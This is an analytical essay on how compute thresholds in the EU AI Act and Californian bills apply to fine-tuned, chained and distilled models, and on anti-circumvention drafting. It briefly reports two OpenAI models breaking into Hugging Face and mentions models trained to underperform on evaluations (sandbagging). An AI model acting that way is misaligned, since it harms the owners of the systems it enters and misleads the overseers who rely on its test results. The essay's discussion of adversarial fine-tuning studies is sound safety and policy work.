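In its guidelines, the European Commission calls a company that changes someone else's model a downstream modifier. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

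The Commission chose a relative measure because each token of further training costs more on a larger model. By the 6ND formula, the number of parameters cancels out when the model's size stays the same:

modification ÷ original = 6ND_m ÷ 6ND_o = D_m ÷ D_o

Here D_m is the number of tokens in the modification and D_o the number in the original training, so the rule is roughly a limit on data. A company could continue training Kimi K2, which was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, on about 5 trillion more before becoming a provider.

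If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold. The limit is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if it is not. These fallback values are strict. For a base model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the ordinary limit is 1.3 × 10^24, forty times the fallback. A modifier therefore has good reason to find the real figure, which it can estimate for most open-weight models from published parameter and token counts.

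Most modifiers will never reach the limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Those that become providers normally have to document only the modification and its new data, and have a copyright policy for that data. A practical reason for such a high limit is the number of modified models. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone.

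Under this limit, a company can add 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training to a large base model that took 10^26 FLOP without becoming a provider, because the addition is 30% of the original compute. If it had used the same 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model from scratch, it would have had to notify the Commission, even though that model would probably have been weaker.

If an outside company had taken DeepSeek's base model and done all the post-training that produced R1, it would have used about 25% of the compute used to train the base model, which is below the limit. It would have turned an ordinary language model into one of the best reasoning models of its time without becoming a provider.

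Composer 2 is a much clearer case. Cursor used about three times the base's compute, or nine times the limit. The only doubt is which operations count. For a base without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as what directly contributes to parameter updates. On a strict reading, that excludes the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Even if attempts took four times as much compute as updates throughout Cursor's training, as they did for INTELLECT-2, the updates would have used 60% of the base's compute, well above the one-third limit. But under the same assumptions, a company that spent 1.6 times the base's compute on reinforcement learning could stay just below the limit.

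Once a modifier is a provider, the ordinary European threshold applies to its model. The guidelines add the compute used to train any weights it started from, so Composer 2's total would be about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company in Cursor's position would have to notify the Commission if it offered the model in Europe. The company might argue that the model is not general-purpose, since the guidelines exclude models that perform only a narrow set of tasks competently and Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialised entirely in coding. That argument seems weak for a model that plans projects, searches the web and follows open-ended written instructions, but the guidelines' examples of narrow models, such as chess programs and speech transcribers, don't settle the question.

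Companies that build products can also take on duties without training a model further. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that a system designed for a low-risk use can move into a higher risk category when someone applies it in a sensitive area. Those rules depend on what the system is for, regardless of compute.

### California's vetoed rule

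California's SB 1047 set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. A model counted as a new "covered model" if it was made by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A model made with less fine-tuning was a "covered model derivative", as were unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer's duty to take reasonable care extended to derivatives, so the company that trained the base model remained responsible for it after a modest change.

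The bill's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations becomes a smaller proportion of the original training compute as base models grow. It is 30% of the compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but only 3% for one trained with 10^27, which is roughly what outsiders think the leading models of 2026 took. The bill would therefore have covered modifications of very large models that the European rule does not cover.

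The bill's fine-tuning clause applied only if the base was already a covered model, meaning it had taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, fine-tuning a smaller base would not have counted. A company could have added 5 × 10^25 operations to a base of 9 × 10^25 and produced a model of 1.4 × 10^26 that the clause didn't cover. SB 53 closes part of this gap by adding the compute used in later training to that of the original run.

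### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards the threshold only if it uses more than 15% of the compute used to train the model, whether in one step or in several added together. They intend this cutoff to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call disguised retraining.

They derive the figure from a scaling law, a formula relating a model's compute to its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. They take loss to fall with compute as follows:

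L ∝ C^(−0.15)

Repeated training runs of the same size differ in loss by about 1%, so they look for an improvement of 2%, large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The new loss must be 98% of the old one:

C_new ÷ C_old = 0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

This means 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

The calculation leaves out the minimum loss in the law it relies on. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), which published the law, puts this minimum at 1.69. No amount of compute can remove it, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent of 0.15 applies only to the loss above the minimum. For Chinchilla, the paper's own model, the formula gives a total loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 can shrink. Reducing the total by 2% means reducing that 0.25 by about 16%, which takes roughly three times the original compute. On the same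 reasoning, the limit would be an increase of about 200%, not 15%.

Neither number is a good measure of dangerous skills. Average loss on general text can stay almost the same while a model becomes far better at one subject, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that drastically improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the pre-training compute. The 15% limit is better understood as a policy choice about how much fine-tuning a regulator can keep track of.

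They also overstate what the proposal would cover. They write that, with a 15% limit, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. But adding 15% to such a model gives only 1.7 × 10^25. For a 15% addition to reach the threshold, the base must already have taken 10^26 ÷ 1.15, or about 8.7 × 10^25. A base of 1.5 × 10^25 would need an addition of nearly six times its original compute. They may have confused the size of the base with the size of the addition, since 1.5 × 10^25 is 15% of 10^26.

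The next table applies the three rules to different combinations of base and later training, ignoring the bill's cost conditions. It uses the American threshold of 10^26 for the 15% proposal.

| Base (FLOP) | Later training | EU guidelines | SB 1047 | 15% proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Modifier becomes provider and must notify | Base too small | Counts, but the total is below 10^26 |
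| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 22%, so no new provider | Base too small | Counts, and the total is above 10^26 |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 27%, so no new provider | New covered model | Counts; base already above 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 5 × 10^25 | 5%, so no new provider | New covered model | Does not count; base already above 10^26 |

Only the European rule covers Composer 2, and it does not cover the other three modifications. In those three cases, the developer of the base model would still have its own duties in Europe, but it can assess only the changes it can foresee.

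Companies can also add parameters to a published model before they continue training it, which researchers call model expansion. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20 to 76% less compute than training a new model of the same ability. The Commission's guidelines would again count the base model's training compute toward the total, but only if the modifier first passes the one-third test.

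### Four companies and one base model

Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Four unrelated companies then modify it in turn. Each starts from the latest version, adds 30% to the compute used so far, and publishes the result.

| Company | Compute added (FLOP) | Running total | Relative to the version it modified | Relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% |
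| Second | 1.56 × 10^24 | 6.76 × 10^24 | 30% | 39% |
| Third | 2.03 × 10^24 | 8.79 × 10^24 | 30% | 51% |
| Fourth | 2.64 × 10^24 | 1.14 × 10^25 | 30% | 66% |

The last version is above the European compute threshold. If a single company had done all the later training, it would have added 186% to the first model's training compute, become the provider of the last version and had to notify the Commission.

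Section 3.2.2 of the guidelines, which covers those who modify models with systemic risk, does not apply to the fourth company. It applies only if the model that the company modified was already classified as having systemic risk and the company became a provider by modifying it. Neither condition holds, because the third company's version took 8.79 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and the fourth company added less than a third of that.

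The ordinary threshold doesn't oblige anyone to notify either, because only a provider has that duty. The first developer is the provider of its own model, and none of the four companies counts as a provider under the one-third rule. If the chain continued in the same way, the total after ten companies would be 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and still no one would have to report it.

The Commission would have two arguments against this result. The first is that "original model" could mean the first model in the chain. The phrase most naturally means the version a company modified, but the guidelines also speak of "the provider of the original model", and the only provider in this chain is the first model's developer. On that reading, the fourth company added 66% of the original's training compute, so it would be the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP and would have to notify the Commission. Even if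 the second company's version became a new original once that company passed the limit, the fourth would still have added 39% of that version's compute.

The other argument is that the one-third threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. The Commission could say that a change that takes a model over the systemic-risk threshold is significant by definition. Both arguments are plausible, but a company that gave the guidelines their ordinary reading would have good reason to think it had no obligations. The Commission could avoid the dispute by using its separate power to classify the last version as having systemic risk, but it would first have to know about the model.

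Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adding the later steps together, which would count all 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP of later training. Their proposal doesn't specify which of the four companies would have to report the total.

### Judging a model by its behaviour

A regulator could instead compare what the model does before and after the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, develops two ways to do this.

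The method they prefer gives each model a score in each of four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

The a's are the original model's scores, and the b's are the modified model's. If d exceeds a chosen limit, the modified model counts as a new model. They set no limit because they regard that as a decision for policymakers.

They chose this sum partly because it accumulates over successive changes, as long as each score keeps moving in the same direction. Suppose four companies in turn each raise a different score by one point. The sum of the changes from the first model to the last is four points, while the largest change in any single score is one. If the limit on the sum were three points, the last model would count as new, but only if the regulator compared it with the first model and not with the version just before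 it. The one-third rule has the same problem of choosing a baseline.

The other method compares answers to individual questions. It measures how often two models agree and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree 80% of the time and chance would produce 50%, κ is 0.6. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and lower values mean their behaviour differs more. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, so it also reflects whether they make the same mistakes.

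The two methods detect different changes. A model can answer many questions differently and still have the same overall scores. It can also start solving much harder questions, which changes its scores a great deal, while most of its answers stay the same.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the scores because general-purpose models are defined by the breadth of what they can do, but they acknowledge that broad scores suit a rule that ignores improvement in a few specific tasks. That is a serious drawback for a regulator worried about a specific danger, because someone who trains a model to help with biological weapons improves it in only a few tasks. Comparing answers would work better here if the regulator chose questions on the dangerous subject.

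Neither method deals well with a model whose safeguards someone has removed. The model may refuse fewer requests without having gained any new abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that such changes affect risk but leave them to later research.

Behavioural tests also come late, because they require a finished model. The original and modified versions must both be tested extensively, and an authority must know that the modified model exists. A modifier can calculate its compute in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore suggest using quantities such as compute and data to predict changes in behaviour, after experiments to establish how well they do so. The Commission offers no such experiments for its one-third rule, which it bases on an "expectation" that this much training will change a model significantly. Testing that expectation would cost far less than training a leading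 model, because researchers could start with small open-weight models.

### Experiments on dangerous capabilities

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous the models could become by trying to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed that a skilled and well-funded attacker would do the same. They trained the models by reinforcement learning in both fields, with access to a web browser for the biology tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

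The modified models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but they were not far ahead. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original models.

OpenAI knows its models better than any attacker would, which makes the test fairly demanding, but the company also wanted to release them. The result mainly compares gpt-oss with what was available in mid-2025. It doesn't show that fine-tuning a stronger base model would add little, and better training methods could later make the same weights more capable.

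No compute threshold required OpenAI to run this test. According to the model card, the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips to train. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold. Under the one-third rule, an outside company could spend about 700,000 chip-hours modifying the model before the company became a provider.

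Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the base model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after pre-training. But the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Filtering therefore protects much less when an attacker can connect the model to a search tool or a collection of documents.

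The experiment used very little training by the law's standards. The models had originally been trained on about 550 billion tokens, so 300 million is about 0.05% of the original amount. The one-third rule would have required more than 180 billion tokens, around 600 times as many. The experiment shows that filtering can make an attack require considerably more training, but an attacker could go far beyond the tested range and still be well below a registration trigger.

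Filtering seems to work less well for hacking. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. A likely reason is that finding flaws in software depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to keep. Knowledge of particular pathogens is probably easier to separate from the rest of biology. Moonshot published the weights in November, so others can train the model further, but the test scores don't show how much training it would take to recover the lost 9.5 points.

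## How far anti-circumvention drafting can reach

An anti-circumvention provision is legal wording meant to cover conduct that avoids a rule's trigger while defeating its purpose. A legislature that wants to protect a compute threshold can count more computation toward it, let an authority designate models by capability, attach the duties to companies instead of models, or forbid arrangements whose main purpose is avoidance.

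### Counting more computation

A company cannot evade a compute threshold by dividing its own training run into stages if the rule counts the compute used for every stage, for generating private synthetic data and for training the weights the company started from. The authority does not need evidence of motive, and most of the figures are in the company's own records.

Pistillo and Villalobos would go further when a developer builds on an existing model. They use the idea of adjusted compute, the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. If reusing a model saves a share s of the compute, then:

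adjusted compute = actual compute ÷ (1 − s)

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate 20 to 76% for model expansion, which gives a multiplier between 1.25 and about 4.2. A developer that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP in this way would have an adjusted total between 3.75 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26, so whether the model crossed the American threshold would depend on the multiplier chosen.

The proposed tenfold allowance for distilled models raises the same difficulty. A student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^25 and cross the European threshold. If distillation really saved only 2.5-fold, the correct figure would be 5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. A legislature would have to fix one number for each technique, and developers would then have a reason to prefer techniques whose number was too low.

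A broader count also forces the legislature to settle more questions in advance. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list several that have no obvious answer. If a model keeps learning after its release, does all the computation used to serve its customers count as training? If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, is every later model with that design covered, however little compute it took? They warn that American states could answer such questions differently, so that a model is covered in one state but not another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries already disagree on key definitions and on scope.

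Inference compute is the hardest to count toward a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos want legislatures to take it into account. Erben and colleagues leave it out unless it is part of training, because the people who use a model decide how much compute to use on each answer. A developer filing a notice before training cannot know how much they will use.

The EU partly remedies overcounting by letting a provider argue that its model is not among the most advanced. But the provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. According to the Commission's guidelines, a provider cannot win an exemption by pointing to its safeguards, because a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

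Even a rule that counts training compute very broadly doesn't stop a developer from reporting a false total. It also doesn't settle who must report when unrelated companies each add a little training to the same open-weight model.

### Designating models by capability

Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

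Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission has to consider, including the model's number of parameters, training data, compute, kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

This power is most useful against a distilled or heavily fine-tuned model with a low compute total and abilities close to the frontier. The Commission doesn't have to show which technique produced those abilities or add up anyone's computing operations.

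The main weakness of designation by Commission decision is timing, because under the guidelines the provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. If a provider crosses the compute threshold without notifying the Commission, its duties date from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine it for the missing notice. A developer that deliberately stays below the threshold therefore risks little by waiting for the Commission to find it. Six months after the decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

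The legal standard for "high-impact capabilities" also changes over time, according to the Commission, because the most advanced models keep improving. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when better models appear, but it becomes harder to argue that it matches the most advanced ones. The Commission could rely on the model's impact instead, though that works better for a widely used model than for an obscure one.

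Proving what a model can do requires tests, and Erben and colleagues describe several problems with them. Scores vary with the wording of the questions, most benchmarks cover narrow tasks, and a low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly. A developer can train a model to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or submit a different version for testing from the one it sells. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

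The Commission can reduce this last problem by running its own tests. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

There is no public sign that the Commission had designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026. The institutions involved are still new. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The scientific panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety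 incidents, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Those companies and their models are well known, and a small developer that has never contacted the Commission would be a harder test of its power to designate models below the threshold.

### Attaching duties to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

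A trigger based on the developer makes many disputes about compute irrelevant. A large developer that trains an unreleased teacher model and sells only the student is covered for its work on both. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that it could report regularly on dangerous new capabilities in any of its models, so nobody would have to decide whether a modified model is a new one. The duties could also cover risks that don't come from a particular model, such as the theft of a valuable training method.

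Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to spread their spending among several companies, but note that courts and regulators have dealt with this before. Company law sometimes holds owners responsible for a company that is separate only on paper. Labour law can treat closely integrated firms as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. With only a few companies at the frontier, they think such attempts would be obvious. Their argument is convincing for subsidiaries of one parent but less so for a contractor or a joint venture of equals, where there may be no common control.

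The $1 billion trigger is also high compared with the cost of a training run. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, a company could pay for nine in a year and stay below the trigger, provided it spent little on anything else. It could also spread a larger programme over two calendar years.

A lower spending threshold would cover more companies, but spending is harder to measure than revenue. Erben and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to decide whether salaries and experiments belong in the cost of training a model. They also cite an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute as it did the year before. At that rate, a fixed spending limit would allow about 4.5 times as much compute after five years. A revenue test, however, would miss a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing.

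Ball and Ramakrishnan consider another objection more serious, that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those companies. Distillation and open-weight models are two of the main ways capabilities spread, so a company trigger is weakest where those methods matter most.

A government can also name the companies it wants to cover. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*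 (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight.

A company on such a list can't get off it by dividing a training run or using less compute. But the accord doesn't cover companies such as Cursor or Moonshot, however capable their models become. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. A binding list would need a criterion for adding companies, so the government would again have to choose some kind of threshold.

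### A clause against avoidance

Many tax laws let the authorities disregard arrangements that people make mainly to avoid tax, and the American merger rules contain a similar provision. A version for AI could read:

1. If the main purpose of an arrangement is to avoid or delay a duty under this law, the authority shall disregard the arrangement and apply the law to the project as a whole.
2. An arrangement includes dividing training among companies, sites or periods, transferring partly trained weights, and training a teacher model for a particular student.
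3. The authority may count only computation that someone has performed or plans to perform. Using a more efficient method or training a less capable model is not an arrangement.
4. If an arrangement increases the cost, duration or total computation of a project and has no substantial benefit except avoiding or delaying a duty, the authority shall presume that avoidance was its main purpose. The developer may prove otherwise.
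5. A developer may ask in advance whether this clause applies to a plan, and the authority must answer within 30 days.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its researchers then find a training method that gives the same capability with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company uses it to save money. Paragraph 3 protects the developer, and making the project cheaper doesn't trigger the presumption in paragraph 4. The result would be the same even if a manager had written that she was delighted to stay below the threshold. The authority would have no hidden computation to add, so the total would remain 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

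The clause would therefore leave a very capable model unregistered. That is the right result for a rule against avoidance, because punishing efficiency would discourage developers from improving their methods. A regulator worried about the model could lower the threshold or use a power to designate individual models.

Two independent companies might train one model together because neither has enough electricity, with each performing 6 × 10^25 operations. Training at two sites takes more computation than training at one, which looks suspicious under paragraph 4, but access to power is a substantial benefit and the companies can produce their electricity contracts, so they do not violate the clause. In California, the model might then go unregistered although it took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because the law's threshold applies to the computation used by one person. To cover this model, a legislature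 would have to change the definition of the developer.

The companies would also have to keep records of why they divided the work. This is the clause's main burden, and it falls on honest developers near the threshold. A large laboratory can easily afford the lawyers, but a smaller one would depend on getting a quick, clear answer under paragraph 5.

An anti-circumvention clause works best against companies that split a training run without an engineering reason, including contractors that no common-control test would cover. The clause would hold these companies to the duties they had tried to avoid. Unlike the ban on splitting cash transactions, it would not make the arrangement a crime.

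Anti-circumvention drafting is much less effective against distillation. Busbridge and colleagues found that training a teacher model for only one student wastes compute, and a developer that did so would probably trigger the presumption of circumvention. But a large laboratory can almost always find another use for a strong teacher, which would give the training a legitimate purpose.

### The provisions compared

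The table considers each provision on its own, against a developer that wants to avoid registering a capable model.

| Route | Count more | Designate by capability | Attach duties to the company | Forbid avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company splits a run into stages | Caught: the law adds the stages together | Partly caught: the authority must first learn of the model | Partly caught: a company can spread its spending over several years | Partly caught: the authority must prove the purpose |
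| Several companies split a run | Partly caught: a total for the model works, but a total for each person may not | Partly caught: the authority must first learn of the model | Partly caught: covers subsidiaries but may miss contractors | Caught: the law treats a planned division as one project |
| Distillation | Partly caught: multipliers are rough, and the teacher may be unknown | Partly caught: tests show broad ability but may miss one dangerous skill | Partly caught: covers large laboratories but not small ones | Partly caught: covers only a teacher with no other real use |
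| Chained fine-tuning by unrelated companies | Partly caught: the total is clear, but the responsible company may not be | Partly caught: the authority must also identify a provider | Missed: every company may be small | Missed: the companies have no common plan |
| Plain non-reporting | Missed: a broader total is no use if nobody reports it | Partly caught: the authority can test a model once it is released | Partly caught: accounts and public lists reveal large companies | Missed: the developer already owes the duty and ignores it |

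Counting more compute toward the threshold catches a run split over time, and a ban on avoidance catches one split among companies, so the two rules work well together. If the authority can also designate models itself, it has some response to every route in the table. That response is only partial, mainly because the authority has to find a model before it can designate it.

### Gaps in knowledge and jurisdiction

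Some gaps exist only because of a law's wording. A legislature can close them by specifying that a joint project has one developer, that "original model" in the European one-third rule means the first model in a chain, or that purchased synthetic data counts toward a model's compute total. These changes may be unpopular, but they don't require new technology or help from abroad.

Even when the law clearly covers a developer, the authority may not know what the developer did. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. If the authority can miss such an incident at one of the world's best-known AI companies, it could easily miss an unannounced training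 run at a small one.

Jurisdiction is a separate obstacle. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so a lot of the evidence is in places where the Commission cannot order anyone to hand it over. A developer that offers nothing in Europe may not have to notify the Commission.

Erben and colleagues examine several methods for checking developers' claims and finding undeclared runs. The table shows which methods need powers that a registration duty doesn't provide.

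| Means of checking | What it can reveal | Powers needed beyond registration |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two compute estimates | Mistakes and inconsistent figures | Few: the Commission can already demand the documents |
| Cloud companies' records | The size and type of a customer's jobs | Access to the records, which the AI Act may not give |
| Customer identification | Who rents enough chips for a large run | A duty on cloud companies to identify customers and report them |
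| Database of clusters | Who owns enough chips for a large run | None for public information; otherwise a duty on owners or chip sellers to report |
| Performance compared with declared compute | Models that seem too capable for their total | None for a public model; access rights for a private one |
| Whistleblowers | Any form of concealment | Protection from retaliation and a secure channel |

Comparing the estimates is the easiest check to introduce. The hardware and 6ND estimates can differ by a factor of two without any misreporting, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a violation. The authority could also calculate a third estimate from the energy used. But all these numbers may come from the developer. If a developer used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP but reported half its chip-hours and half its token count, the hardware and 6ND estimates would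 agree on 9 × 10^24.

Cloud companies' records would provide a figure for training compute that doesn't come from the developer. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them for several weeks probably carried out a large training run. The records normally give only an upper limit, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. They are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google. Since the legal power to demand the records is uncertain, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer them as proof of compliance, though a developer with something to hide would not do so.

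Identifying customers helps find undeclared training runs. European banks have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering, and Executive Order 14110 would have required American cloud companies to do the same for foreign customers training powerful models. A developer could still avoid detection by renting from several companies, unless those companies shared their reports, as Seferis and Fist propose.

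A database of clusters could start with public information, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. The revoked executive order went further and required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at top speed. A training run using 40% of the top speed of a cluster just below this limit would pass the European threshold in about three days and the American one in about a month. A European database would therefore need a much lower limit. Rahman's proposed chip registry would serve the same purpose for smaller sites.

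An authority can also check a developer's reported compute against a rough estimate worked out from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the developer in the earlier example could report half its true total without arousing suspicion. A larger gap might come from hidden training, a better algorithm or distillation from a strong teacher model, and the estimate can't show which. The method is therefore more useful for choosing models to examine than for proving that a developer lied. That may be enough for designation, because the Commission only has to establish what the model can do.

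Whistleblowers can reveal what technical records usually can't, including why a developer divided its work. The AI Office has opened a secure reporting channel, and an EU directive protects people who report violations of the AI Act. But employees in California or Beijing may not be able to rely on that directive against a local employer.

Registration alone gives an authority a good way to check developers that come forward. The authority relies mainly on cloud companies, chip sellers and insiders to find the others, and a compute threshold does not regulate these sources.

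### Small developers and changing thresholds

Broader rules can reach people the legislature never meant to regulate. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission raised the compute figure it uses to identify general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP. An earlier draft had included smaller models that academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained purely for research. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

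Pistillo and Villalobos argue that counting fine-tuning would not burden small organisations. At the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, fifteen per cent of a run would cost about $15 million, which few such organisations could afford. The argument is weaker for their proposal to lower the European threshold to 10^24 FLOP for distilled models, since a run of that size would cost only about $1 million. A small company or a university with a large grant could afford that.

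Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues want it to identify the leading models, so they would raise it as training runs grow. One option is to keep it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run, which would be 10^26 FLOP if that run used 10^27. They also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and publishing forecasts of future thresholds, because a training run can take two to six months and developers need to know which rules will apply when it ends.

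Laboratories could manipulate a threshold tied to the largest run. If the threshold were a tenth of that run, a laboratory that announced a run of 10^28 FLOP would raise it to 10^27 for all models, including its own smaller ones. Erben and colleagues mention this risk of strategic disclosure and lean towards continuous assessment by an expert body.

Raising the threshold also lets developers train much more capable models while staying below it. If the largest runs grow fivefold each year, a threshold that kept pace with them would rise 25-fold in two years. If training methods also become three to ten times as efficient each year, a developer just below the new threshold could train a model that would take 225 to 2,500 times the present threshold with today's methods.

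A legislature worried about a fixed level of danger would have to lower the threshold instead. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 after two years to cover the same capability. The lower threshold would also cover many older and weaker models. Erben and colleagues therefore regard lowering it as a last resort and point to Article 51(1)(b) as the way to deal with dangerous smaller models. This answer is incomplete, because designation under that article depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones. A dangerous model could fall below a rising threshold and also be too far behind the leading models to be designated.

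Separating the duty to notify from the heavier duties may work better. Above a low threshold, a developer would file a short notice stating its compute total, how it estimated that total, and the names of any base model or teacher model it knowingly used. Above a higher threshold, or after designation, it would also have to evaluate the model and manage the risks. The low threshold could fall as training became more efficient without creating much work for anyone, while the higher one tracked the compute used to train frontier models. The designation test would also have to include fixed levels of dangerous capability.

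The EU already has part of such a system. Providers of general-purpose models have to document their training compute, training time and energy use, and the AI Office can ask to see the records. But providers that release models under a free and open-source licence are exempt under certain conditions, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission may therefore have the least information about some of the models that are easiest for other companies to build on. Filing a one-page notice for the larger open models would take their developers very little work.
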